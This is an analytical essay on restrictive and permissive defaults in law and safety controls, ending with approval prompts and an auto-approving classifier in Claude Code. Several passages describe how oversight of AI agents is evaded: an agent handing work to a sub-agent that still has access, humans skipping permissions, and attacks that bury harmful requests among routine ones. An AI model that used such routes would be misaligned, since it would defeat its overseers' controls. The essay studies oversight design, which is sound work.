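The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait as practice. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it almost too inadequate for words. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude lie between runaway self-improvement and an AI of extreme ability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because the older models keep working on research during each wait.

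The waiting period also fails in the permissive direction. If the agency is short of staff, distracted, or unsure, the 90 days run out and the company may use its most powerful model to develop the next one. The agency has to act if it wants more time. The wait would fail in the restrictive direction if it ended only when the model passed its tests. Developers would complain about the queue, with some justification, but they would also have a strong reason to lobby for an agency with enough staff to clear it.

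## Sunset clauses: laws and rules that expire

Expiry has opposite effects on restrictions and permissions. When Amodei's proposed 90-day waiting period ends, the AI company may use its new model for research, whereas a manufacturer has to stop selling a drug when its European approval runs out.

A sunset clause ends a law or rule on a set date unless legislators re-enact it. Its failure direction depends on whether the expiring provision is a permission or a restriction, since people can do less after a permission expires and more after a restriction does. Either can happen without anyone choosing it, because a deadlocked legislature is enough to let the provision expire.

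### A surveillance power and a gun ban

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, permits intelligence agencies to collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. This permission expires on a set date unless Congress renews it.

The 1994 assault weapons ban was a restriction with a ten-year sunset. It stopped companies from making and selling many semi-automatic weapons, and magazines that held more than ten rounds, for civilians. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, then rejected the whole bill by 90 to 8. The House never voted on renewal. The ban ended on 13 September 2004, and manufacturers could immediately sell the weapons again.

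Because of the sunset clause, the ban's opponents only had to wait for it to expire instead of passing a repeal. Since it expired, its supporters have needed a new law to restore it. They came closest in July 2022, when the House passed a bill by 217 to 213, but the Senate didn't take it up.

### Eight deadlines for Section 702

Congress extended Section 702 at seven of its first eight deadlines.

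| Deadline | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2012 | Extended it for five years |
| 31 December 2017 | Extended it for under three weeks |
| 19 January 2018 | Extended it for almost six years |
| 31 December 2023 | Extended it to April, in the annual defence bill |
| 19 April 2024 | Extended it for two years, with new limits on FBI searches |
| 20 April 2026 | Extended it for ten days |
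| 30 April 2026 | Extended it for six weeks |
| 12 June 2026 | Let it lapse |

The 2026 dispute was over privacy. The agencies inevitably collect messages between their foreign targets and Americans, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2026) reports that libertarian-leaning House Republicans demanded votes on new privacy limits before any long renewal.

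The House then passed a three-year extension with modest reforms. Its bill would also have permanently banned central bank digital currencies, a form of government-issued digital money unrelated to surveillance, according to Fox News' *Congress extends controversial spy law for 45 days*. The Senate swiftly rejected the bill. The House instead approved the six-week extension by 261 votes to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). On 11 June, the House failed to pass another short extension and left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026).

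### Spying after the power expired

Collection under Section 702 continued after the power expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the repeal took effect automatically on 12 June, but a transition clause keeps each existing order in force until it expires. A special court approves the surveillance for a year at a time. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, dates the latest approval to 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027, about nine months after the lapse.

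Companies can't use the lapse as a reason to refuse to hand over data. Yahoo tried this in 2008, after the predecessor of Section 702 had expired, and the court ruled that the government's demand was still valid. Companies that comply also remain legally protected against lawsuits for doing so.

Section 702 therefore fails toward less capability, but after a delay that the government can partly control. The government got its yearly approval about a month before the April deadline. If the approval had come the day before the power lapsed, collection could have continued for almost another year.

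Once the approval expires, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the anoni.net community, gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The court would have to approve about 960 orders a day to cover them all, so most of the collection would have to end unless the agencies had another legal basis. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the secretary of state to have the agencies find other ways of collecting the intelligence and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap.

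The delay weakens the sunset, but it may also have made the lapse possible. The government says over three-fifths of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702, according to Michigan Public (2026). Few politicians would want to end the programme suddenly, and a House leader had argued in April that the country couldn't let it "go dark". Because the delay kept that from happening immediately, members could hold out for reforms at little immediate risk. Another cause, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, was that Democratic support for the law collapsed after President Trump picked a loyalist mortgage official to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily.

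The lapse may be temporary. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the power. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reported a plan to do so through the annual defence bill, before a new Democratic majority, which would probably insist on reforms, takes office. The matter was still unsettled on 18 November.

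### State agencies with an end date

American states have tried sunsets on a much larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 states followed within a few years. Under these laws an agency closes on a set date unless the legislature reviews it and votes to keep it. Common Cause, a citizens' group that had promoted the idea, reported in 1982 that states had reviewed about 1,500 agencies and abolished roughly one in five.

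That is a much higher rate than for most expiring laws, but most of the abolished agencies were minor boards. Texas has one of the most active review commissions. Since 1977 it has closed about 40 agencies outright, fewer than one in ten of those it reviewed, and merged about 50 more into other bodies. Reviews take a lot of staff time, and by 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws.

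Closing an agency often removes a restriction. If a state abolishes the board that licenses barbers, anyone may cut hair. This is usually harmless, and many supporters of sunset laws wanted it. In 2019, however, the Texas legislature failed to agree on the future of the board that licenses plumbers, and both the board and the state's plumbing law were about to expire. Governor Greg Abbott extended both by executive order, using emergency powers left over from Hurricane Harvey two years earlier. He argued that Texas needed qualified plumbers for the rebuilding.

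### Medicare's automatic pay cut

Some laws impose restrictions automatically unless legislators stop them. In 1997 Congress created the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula for controlling what Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, spent on doctors. It set a spending target that grew roughly with the economy. If spending exceeded the target, Medicare had to cut the fees it paid doctors.

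A cut of about 5% took effect in 2002. Congress overrode the formula 17 times between 2003 and 2014 and abolished it in 2015.

The overrides made the next cut harder to accept. Most of them postponed a cut without forgiving the overspending behind it, so the formula required larger cuts later to recover the money. Suppose the formula requires a 5% cut every year and Congress cancels each one without changing the target. After five years, fees would have to fall by 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, to reach the level the formula requires. The actual cut due in April 2015 was 21%, and many doctors might have stopped seeing Medicare patients if Congress had let it happen.

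In June 2010 Congress missed its own deadline for an override. Medicare held doctors' claims for about two weeks to give Congress more time, then started paying them at rates 21% lower. Within days Congress restored the old rates retroactively.

The formula also gave individual doctors no reason to economise. A doctor who ordered fewer tests got the same percentage cut as one who ordered more, so doctors did better by lobbying together against the cut. An AI rule that slowed every company whenever the industry as a whole missed a safety target would have the same weakness.

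### Why renewals usually pass

Rebecca Kysar, a law professor, examined expiring tax breaks in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) and made a broader case against temporary laws in *Lasting Legislation* (2011). An end date is meant to make legislators review whether a law works, but they often renew dozens of tax breaks together in one bill, with little attention to any of them.

Bundling can also lead a senator who would vote against warrantless surveillance by itself to vote for a defence bill that contains it, because opposing the bill would hold up military pay and equipment. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding Section 702 to this year's defence bill for that reason, calling it "a serious procedural and substantive failure" to do so without proper debate and a vote.

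The people who benefit from an expiring law have a strong reason to turn up at every deadline. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981 as a temporary measure, and companies that used it had to win about 16 extensions before it became permanent in 2015. Kysar argues that politicians gain from this arrangement too, because each deadline brings lobbyists and campaign donations. (A lobbyist should pay less for two more years of a tax break than for a permanent one, though, so sunsets may spread the lobbying out more than they increase it.)

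Reviews are thin partly because they happen late. The Senate passed the first renewal of Section 702 on 28 December 2012, three days before the deadline, after voting down every amendment. Any change would have sent the bill back to the House with almost no time left.

These pressures tend to save permissions that organised groups depend on. A restriction is more vulnerable, because the people it protects are often scattered and may not know it exists, while the companies it restrains know when it expires. But restrictions can also survive when their supporters are organised. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a record of racial discrimination to get federal approval before changing their election rules, a requirement that was supposed to last five years. Civil rights groups fought for it at every deadline, and Congress renewed it four times before the Supreme Court disabled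 it in 2013.

### The case for an end date

Jacob Gersen, also a law professor, is more favourable in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argues that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, which legislators have to address before they know much about them. They can pass a law now and use what they learn when it comes up for renewal. The argument applies well to AI, because a rule based on this year's models may make little sense in three years.

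The record of Section 702 gives his argument some support. In December 2024, eight months after Congress renewed the law, a federal judge backed the view that searching the collected data for Americans' messages requires a warrant or a recognised exception (Brookings, *A key intelligence law expires in April*). The surveillance court has rejected that view. Without a deadline in 2026, Congress could easily have left the disagreement to the courts.

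The deadlines have probably changed the FBI's behaviour as well. Its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 renewal wrote stricter approval procedures into law. The FBI had started tightening its own rules before then, so the law can't explain the whole drop, but an agency that needs a renewal has a good reason to behave better before the vote.

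A sunset also moves the burden of proof to those who want the law to continue. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 60% chance of wanting to end a surveillance power, independently of one another. If the power is permanent, all three must agree to repeal it, and the chance of that is

0.6³ = 22%.

If the power has an end date, it survives only if all three agree to renew it, so the chance that it ends is

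1 − 0.4³ = 94%.

If each politician has a 60% chance of wanting to keep an AI safety rule, a permanent rule has a 94% chance of surviving, and one with an end date has a 22% chance. The politicians hold the same opinions in both cases. Real politicians bargain with each other, so their votes aren't independent, and a must-pass bill can save either kind of law. Still, anyone who wants a restrictive default should put end dates on permissions and think hard before putting them on restrictions.

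### Cruz's temporary waivers

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would give companies temporary waivers from particular federal regulations so that they could test or sell AI products. The text in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025) gives each waiver a term of two years. When a waiver lapses, the company has to obey those regulations again, so the failure direction is restrictive.

The terms of renewal are much less so. A company may renew a waiver four times, for a total of ten years. The director of the White House science office "shall grant" each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement and not put it right. The director doesn't have to ask the agency whose rule is waived. This is close to the automatic renewal that turns a software lease into a standing grant.

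The company also benefits if an agency doesn't respond to its initial application. The agency has 90 days to respond and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, the director must presume that it doesn't object. If it refuses in time, the company can appeal to the director, who can overrule it.

A waiver's effect could also become permanent. Every year the director would send Congress a list of waived rules that companies had operated safely without, and Congress could repeal those rules through a fast procedure that avoids a Senate filibuster. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, therefore described companies as escaping regulations "temporarily—and perhaps permanently".

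Companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. If 50 companies ignore a rule for two years and nobody gets hurt, the rule may well be unnecessary. But much of the evidence would come from companies that want the rule repealed, and two years without harm would be weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

Cruz introduced the bill in September 2025, and PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* called it an unprecedented mechanism for deregulation. The idea has spread to finance. Woodall (2026) wrote in *Sandbox or Quicksand* in August that both chambers were considering AI exemptions from federal financial laws. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Letter to Congress Opposing “AI Sandbox” Provision in CLARITY Act* (2026) objected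 that firms could seek exemptions from consumer protections just by asserting that they were small businesses testing something innovative.

### Safety duties that expire after three years

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report on each new model and submit to independent audits. According to an analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, these duties and the legal basis for the federal centre that tests AI models would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that nobody had formally introduced the draft.

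The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that this part had drawn significant pushback. Its expiry would let states regulate again. If the federal duties on companies lapsed at the same time, companies would again have to follow any state laws still on the books, such as California's. That is a reasonable fallback, but there is a danger that Congress might renew one part without the other.

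| What Congress renews | Federal safety duties | State laws on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | Apply | Blocked |
| Neither part | End | Can apply again |
| Only the federal duties | Apply | Can apply again |
| Only the block on state laws | End | Blocked |

If the federal duties expired but the block on state laws remained, AI companies would face neither set of rules, so they would have a strong financial reason to lobby for that outcome. Congress could prevent it by adding one sentence that ends the block whenever the federal duties end.

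Cato mainly worries that three years is too short for such an elaborate system. The audits wouldn't begin until a year after the law passed, so Congress would have about two years of results when it had to decide. Companies might also put off spending on compliance if they expected the duties to expire.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would block state laws on safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, and the block has no end date. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, points out that nothing ties the block to the federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, the block could stay in force permanently, which would produce the outcome in the last row of the table without a vote in Congress.

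The FRONTIER Act puts a short time limit on emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. When an order lapsed, the company could resume the suspended activity, even if the danger remained and officials had only failed to finish the paperwork in time.

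The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, has the opposite default, since a shutdown order stays in force if officials do nothing. A short limit makes sense after the sweeping export order against Anthropic in June. But when an emergency order expires, everything doesn't have to be restored at once. The company could be allowed to use the model internally for safety testing, with customers let back only after someone decides the risk has passed.

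## How people work around restrictive defaults

People who work beside a control every day can often get around it in minutes. German inspectors examined 202 disabled factory safety devices and found that disabling one had taken about 12 minutes on average. Disabling a device is a workaround, a practice that maintains capability when the control would have reduced it. Some workarounds are secret, but managers know about many of them, and a few are company policy.

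### Bypassed guards on factory machines

Many of the disabled devices were switches on guard doors. One half of the switch is on the door and the other is on the machine's frame, and opening the door separates them, which stops the machine. A worker can keep the machine running with the door open by unscrewing the door's half and leaving it plugged into the frame.

In a 2006 study by the German accident insurers that now belong to DGUV, their umbrella body, 940 people answered a questionnaire about protective devices on machines in metalworking firms. About two-thirds of them were inspectors or company safety staff. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed just under 37% of the devices, which Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, split into 14% all the time and 23% some of the time. Nobody counted the devices, and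 companies' own safety staff gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

Inspectors found the 202 cases on routine visits or heard about them from staff, so the sample probably overrepresents bypasses that were easy to spot. Managers tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of cases. The guard often blocked the view of the person adjusting the tool. Among machines where workers had bypassed a device for set-up or automatic running, 30% to 40% had no safe way to do the job with the device on. But when workers had disabled a device for a particular task, it was still off in 69% of cases when the machine went back to automatic running.

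On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors rated the danger from the bypasses at 4.23 on average, and operators rated it at 2.53. The operators' view is understandable. Suppose reaching past a disabled guard causes an injury once in 20,000 times. After 1,000 reaches each, 95% of operators will never have been hurt, and their long experience will suggest that the guard is unnecessary. Among 100 operators, the factory should still expect about five injuries.

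A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 10% of them permanently. This isn't directly comparable with the 2006 figure, because it counts machines instead of devices and covers more industries. Just over half the respondents said a superior had known about a bypass. Where superiors tolerated bypassing, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Lax managers may well cause accidents, but respondents who know a company well may also be more aware of both what its managers tolerate and what accidents it has had.

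### Drift toward the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered an explanation that doesn't require anybody to be reckless. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured a workplace as a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second gives the staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

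People constantly move around inside this space because instructions leave some details of a job for them to fill in. Rasmussen noted that civil servants can go on strike by following their rules exactly. Managers push away from the financial boundary and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures tend to move the work toward the safety boundary. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while it lasts. Extra safety margin may not help for long either, because people adapt and use it up.

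People can usually tell when they are approaching the financial and workload boundaries. The safety boundary is harder to see, especially when a system has several layers of protection. Suppose the overnight agent makes one dangerous mistake a month, and its permission list, its monitor and a delay before changes go live each independently stop 90% of these mistakes.

| Safeguards still working | Mistakes that get through | Average time between damaging mistakes |
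|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 83 years |
| 2 | 1% | 8 years |
| 1 | 10% | 10 months |
| 0 | 100% | 1 month |

An engineer who switches off the delay because it slows everyone down will probably see no harm for years. But if another team has already loosened the permission list without telling her, her change raises the company's accident rate from one every eight years to one every ten months, and she can't tell this from her own work.

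Rasmussen found this pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987, in which the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized and 193 people died. Separate parts of the business had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking. Each was trying to save time or money, and none could easily see how its decisions combined with those of the others. He thought court reports on Bhopal and Chernobyl showed a similar drift.

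These cases are all disasters, and investigators don't write reports on companies that took the same shortcuts without an accident, or on companies that never drifted. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later computer simulation, reproduced the drift he described. Its designers built it from his theory, so it shows that the theory is internally consistent but can't show how often real companies behave that way. The German surveys are better evidence of that. In the 2006 questionnaire, 43% of the answers about why people bypassed guards were about saving time, pressure to perform or raising output.

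### The night before Challenger

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how experts gradually stopped treating a recurring problem as a warning, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach them, but on several flights it did. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

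In 1985 NASA set a restrictive default by placing a launch constraint on the shuttle's booster joint. The shuttle could not fly until someone either resolved the problem with the joint or signed a waiver. A manager signed waivers for six flights in a row. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster treated these waivers as reckless. Diane Vaughan expected to find the same, but in a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes, she says the apparent violations turned out to be "completely in accordance with NASA rules".

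Forecasters expected a freezing night at the launch site on 27 January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. The company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. NASA normally expected contractors to show that their equipment was ready to fly. In SmartBrief's account of the teleconference, NASA managers instead pressed Thiokol for data to prove the concern. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

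Changing the burden of proof was enough to change the outcome because the evidence Thiokol presented that evening was unclear. Its charts showed gas getting past the seals on the coldest flight, but also on one of the warmest. Most of the engineers agreed that the analysis was unlikely to convince managers. The commission later found a much clearer pattern by looking at all 24 earlier flights, including those without seal damage. Seals were damaged on all four flights with colder joints, but on only three of the 20 with warmer joints. If temperature made no difference, the seven flights with seal damage would include the four coldest only about once in 300 times. Nobody had put these figures together by that evening. Under NASA's usual rule, that gap in the analysis would have been a reason to delay the launch.

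Many people blame the pressure to keep to the launch schedule. Vaughan thought that was only part of it. AHRQ PSNet (2005), a US government site on patient safety, summarises two other causes from her book, which are that knowledge stayed in separate parts of the organisation and that people explained away unwelcome test results. In support of her view, NASA could have launched that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F, so managers who believed the cold was deadly had an easy way to reduce the danger. (Even that was below Thiokol's limit, however.)

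Rasmussen's account best explains cases where people know they are taking a shortcut and think it worthwhile, while Vaughan's best explains cases where they no longer see it as a shortcut. Both happened in the German factories, where workers disabled guards to save time and those who worked without them came to think the danger was low.

### Barcodes on the doorjamb

Hospitals introduced barcode checks to stop nurses giving patients the wrong medicine. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and a computer compares them with the prescription. If they don't match or something won't scan, the nurse has to either correct the problem or override the check and give a reason.

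In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give out medicines, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes for them.

Nurses overrode the medicine barcode check for 31,772 of 307,698 doses (10.3%), or about a thousand a day, and the patient check 4.2% of the time. For more than three-quarters of the medicine overrides, the only reason given was that the barcode wouldn't scan. About 60% of the patient overrides involved a missing or unreadable wristband. Patients had chewed some wristbands and soaked others. Batteries died, and some computer carts were too big to fit into patients' rooms.

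Many of these overrides were probably right, since a wet wristband is not a good reason to deny a patient medicine. Other workarounds were more dangerous. Some nurses stuck extra copies of patients' barcodes to carts, doorjambs and supply cupboards, or wore several on a belt ring. They could then scan a barcode without going near the patient, and could easily scan the wrong one. Other nurses muted the alarms so that patients could sleep.

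When nurses override the system, they leave a note with a reason, but scanning a copy of a wristband's barcode on a doorjamb leaves the same record as scanning the wristband itself. The 10.3% therefore counts only the workarounds that nurses disclosed, and we can't infer much from it about how often they used the hidden ones.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) reported a new observational study which found that problems with barcode checks were still widespread thirteen years after Koppel and colleagues' paper.

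### Three million explanations a year

Hospitals restrict who may read a patient's records. A strict rule could be fatal if an unconscious patient arrives and the doctor on duty isn't authorized to read their records, so many systems include emergency access, which lets staff open the records if they state a reason. The hospital is supposed to check the reasons later.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions. Staff used them too often for them to count as exceptions. The hospital could not feasibly have audited the log for misuse because it was so large and so many of the reasons staff gave were uninformative.

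*Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, by Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, describes a large teaching hospital in Buenos Aires where, from July 2013, staff who didn't meet the access rules had to choose a reason from a pop-up window or type their own. Over the next year, staff opened records 20.5 million times, and about 15% of these openings, roughly 3.1 million, needed a reason. Spending one minute reviewing each reason would take about 51,000 hours a year, or the work of nearly 30 full-time staff.

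In the second half of the year, staff typed their own reasons much less often. Alassia and colleagues suspect that many had switched to "patient under my care", which let them in with two clicks. The system didn't check whether this was true, though some may have chosen it because it was. But of the million or so reasons staff typed over the year, 52% were nonsense or unclear abbreviations.

Much of the rest came from people who plainly needed access. Nutrition staff accounted for 19% of the typed reasons, and referrals and billing for about 12% each. The hospital had left these jobs out of its rules, so people had to explain the same ordinary task repeatedly. It planned to add the jobs to the rules, which should leave fewer explanations and make them easier to check.

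### Cloudflare's permissive turn

Nurses and machine operators work around controls that other people chose, but a company that runs a control can change its default. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites and filters out attacks, changed its default after two outages in late 2025.

On 18 November, according to Cloudflare's report, a database change doubled the size of a file that its software used to tell people from bots. The file then listed more than the 200 traits the software could handle, so the software crashed, and visitors to many websites got error pages for about three hours. An older version of the software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also turned away people. The restrictive default was an accident of how engineers had written the program, not a decision to take websites offline whenever bot scoring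 failed.

A second outage on 5 December lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. In its report on that outage, the company said it was replacing "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" across its critical systems. If a configuration file was corrupt, the software would log the error and either return to a known good state or let traffic through without a score. Some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed. Cloudflare also promised to release configuration changes gradually, which deals more directly with the cause, since both faults had spread across its network within minutes.

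This change is sensible for bot scores, because a few hours of extra bots harm most websites far less than a few hours offline. Going back to the last good file is even better, because the filter keeps working with slightly old information. The case for failing open is much weaker for the firewall that blocks break-in attempts on websites. The December outage began while Cloudflare was changing that firewall to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw that let attackers run their own code on a web server. If the firewall had failed open that week, websites would have stayed up, but attackers might have been running code on some of them.

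Customer pressure is likely to push companies like Cloudflare too far toward failing open. Customers complain about an outage within minutes, but they may take months to discover a break-in and never connect it with a few minutes when the firewall was down.

### Six kinds of workaround

The cases so far fit into six kinds. They differ in who knows about them and in what an auditor could find afterwards.

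| Workaround | Example | Who knows | What trace it leaves | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling the control | A worker takes the switch off a guard door | The workers, and often their manager | Altered equipment, until someone puts it back | The job can't be done with the control on, and something else protects people |
| Approving everything | Staff click "patient under my care" every time | Mainly the people approving | A full record with hardly any refusals | Seldom, though it is understandable when nearly every request is harmless |
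| Renewing automatically | A script confirms the overnight agent's access at midnight | Whoever set it up, and perhaps close colleagues | A perfect record | The automatic check tests something that matters |
| Making an exception permanent | NASA waives the same launch constraint six times | Nearly everyone involved | A string of waivers, or one with no end date | The exception turns out to be a normal part of the job |
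| Redefining the trigger | Cloudflare lets traffic through when a file is corrupt | Management, and sometimes the public | The old and new versions of the rule | The old trigger caught the wrong things |
| Moving the work | An engineer runs the agent from a personal account | The people doing the work | Nothing in the control's own records | The new place has controls that are at least as good |

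The copied barcodes and automatic renewal both supply the signal that a control checks for without the condition that the signal is supposed to prove. So do the flags that Australian train drivers wedged against their pedals.

Redefining the trigger is the most respectable workaround, and it can be the hardest to judge. Anthropic gave serious reasons when it replaced its promise to pause, as Cloudflare did for its new defaults. Timing helps outsiders judge these changes. A company that changes a trigger after studying many false trips has probably learned from them, but if it makes the change shortly before it would have to stop, outsiders have good reason to suspect that it decided to continue first and then looked for reasons.

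Work can also move outside a restriction without anyone breaking a rule, such as when a developer splits a large training run into smaller ones to stay under a limit. The overnight agent might similarly pass its work to a sub-agent in another department if it finds that the sub-agent still has access to the live service. The control on the original agent would work correctly, and its log would show that it stopped on time, even though the work continued.

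A single control can go through several of these in turn. Suppose the engineer on call reads the agent's log carefully every midnight for a month and finds nothing wrong. She starts confirming without reading it. After being woken for the twentieth time, she writes the script. When the script fails one night and customers complain, her manager exempts the agent from the midnight check until the end of the quarter, and nobody remembers to end the exemption. (Coding agents make the early part of this slide easy to measure, because they record how people answer each request for approval.)

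At each step, the company could have asked whether the midnight check was worth having. If the agent's log is harmless almost every night, a weekly review of a few risky changes might catch more than a nightly review of everything. A workaround is often the first sign that a control is badly designed, and companies that only punish people for workarounds lose that warning. If Koppel's hospitals had disciplined nurses for overriding the barcode check, some nurses would have found a working scanner. Others would have stuck another barcode to the doorjamb, which would have reduced recorded overrides without restoring the check.

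## Approval prompts in coding agents: a measured case

Anthropic has data on how people answered the approval prompts in Claude Code, whereas hospital records can't show how often nurses scanned a copied barcode. Anthropic also paid for an experiment to measure how many dangerous commands the prompts stopped.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (24 March 2026) called the original default "purposefully conservative". Claude Code could read files, but it asked the user before changing one or running a command. If nobody answered, it waited, so the overnight agent might ask at five past ten to run some tests and still be waiting when the staff came in.

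### Turning the questions off

Users could stop the interruptions by clicking "don't ask again" or by writing a rule that approved certain commands in advance. They could also turn off all the prompts by starting the program with a setting named dangerously-skip-permissions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Some rules allowed any command. Far more allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts turned off.

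Users are tempted to choose *Don't ask again* because the request in front of them is usually harmless, but they then approve a whole class of commands while thinking about only one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents seek approval, points out that such choices silently widen what the agent may do.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

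Users who kept the prompts approved 93% of requests according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering account of the March launch, and 97% according to Anthropic's August article.

Even careful review could produce a high approval rate. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work is better evidence, since they were evidently willing to object to some things. However, a developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgment.

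Independent surveys suggest that approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many, is common. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

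Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% versus 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could otherwise have explained it because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more prompts.

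### The planted command

People may misreport their own habits, so a better test is to show them a dangerous request and see what they do. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

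The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught and 5% of those it missed, so they did little to compensate for its misses.

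People also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of this drop may reflect a change in who was being measured, if people who click quickly reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. But it fits the argument of *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) that asking for approval more often can reduce protection.

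Suppose one guard shows a person every action, and the person grows so tired of reviewing that they block only 5% of the dangerous ones. Another guard shows only the actions it flags as risky. It misses 30% of the dangerous ones, but its reviewer is less tired and blocks 17% of those it shows. The second guard therefore stops 0.7 × 17%, or about 12%, of dangerous actions, more than twice as many as the first. An attacker could exploit the first guard by hiding a harmful request among hundreds of dull ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks of this sort.

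### What the test leaves out

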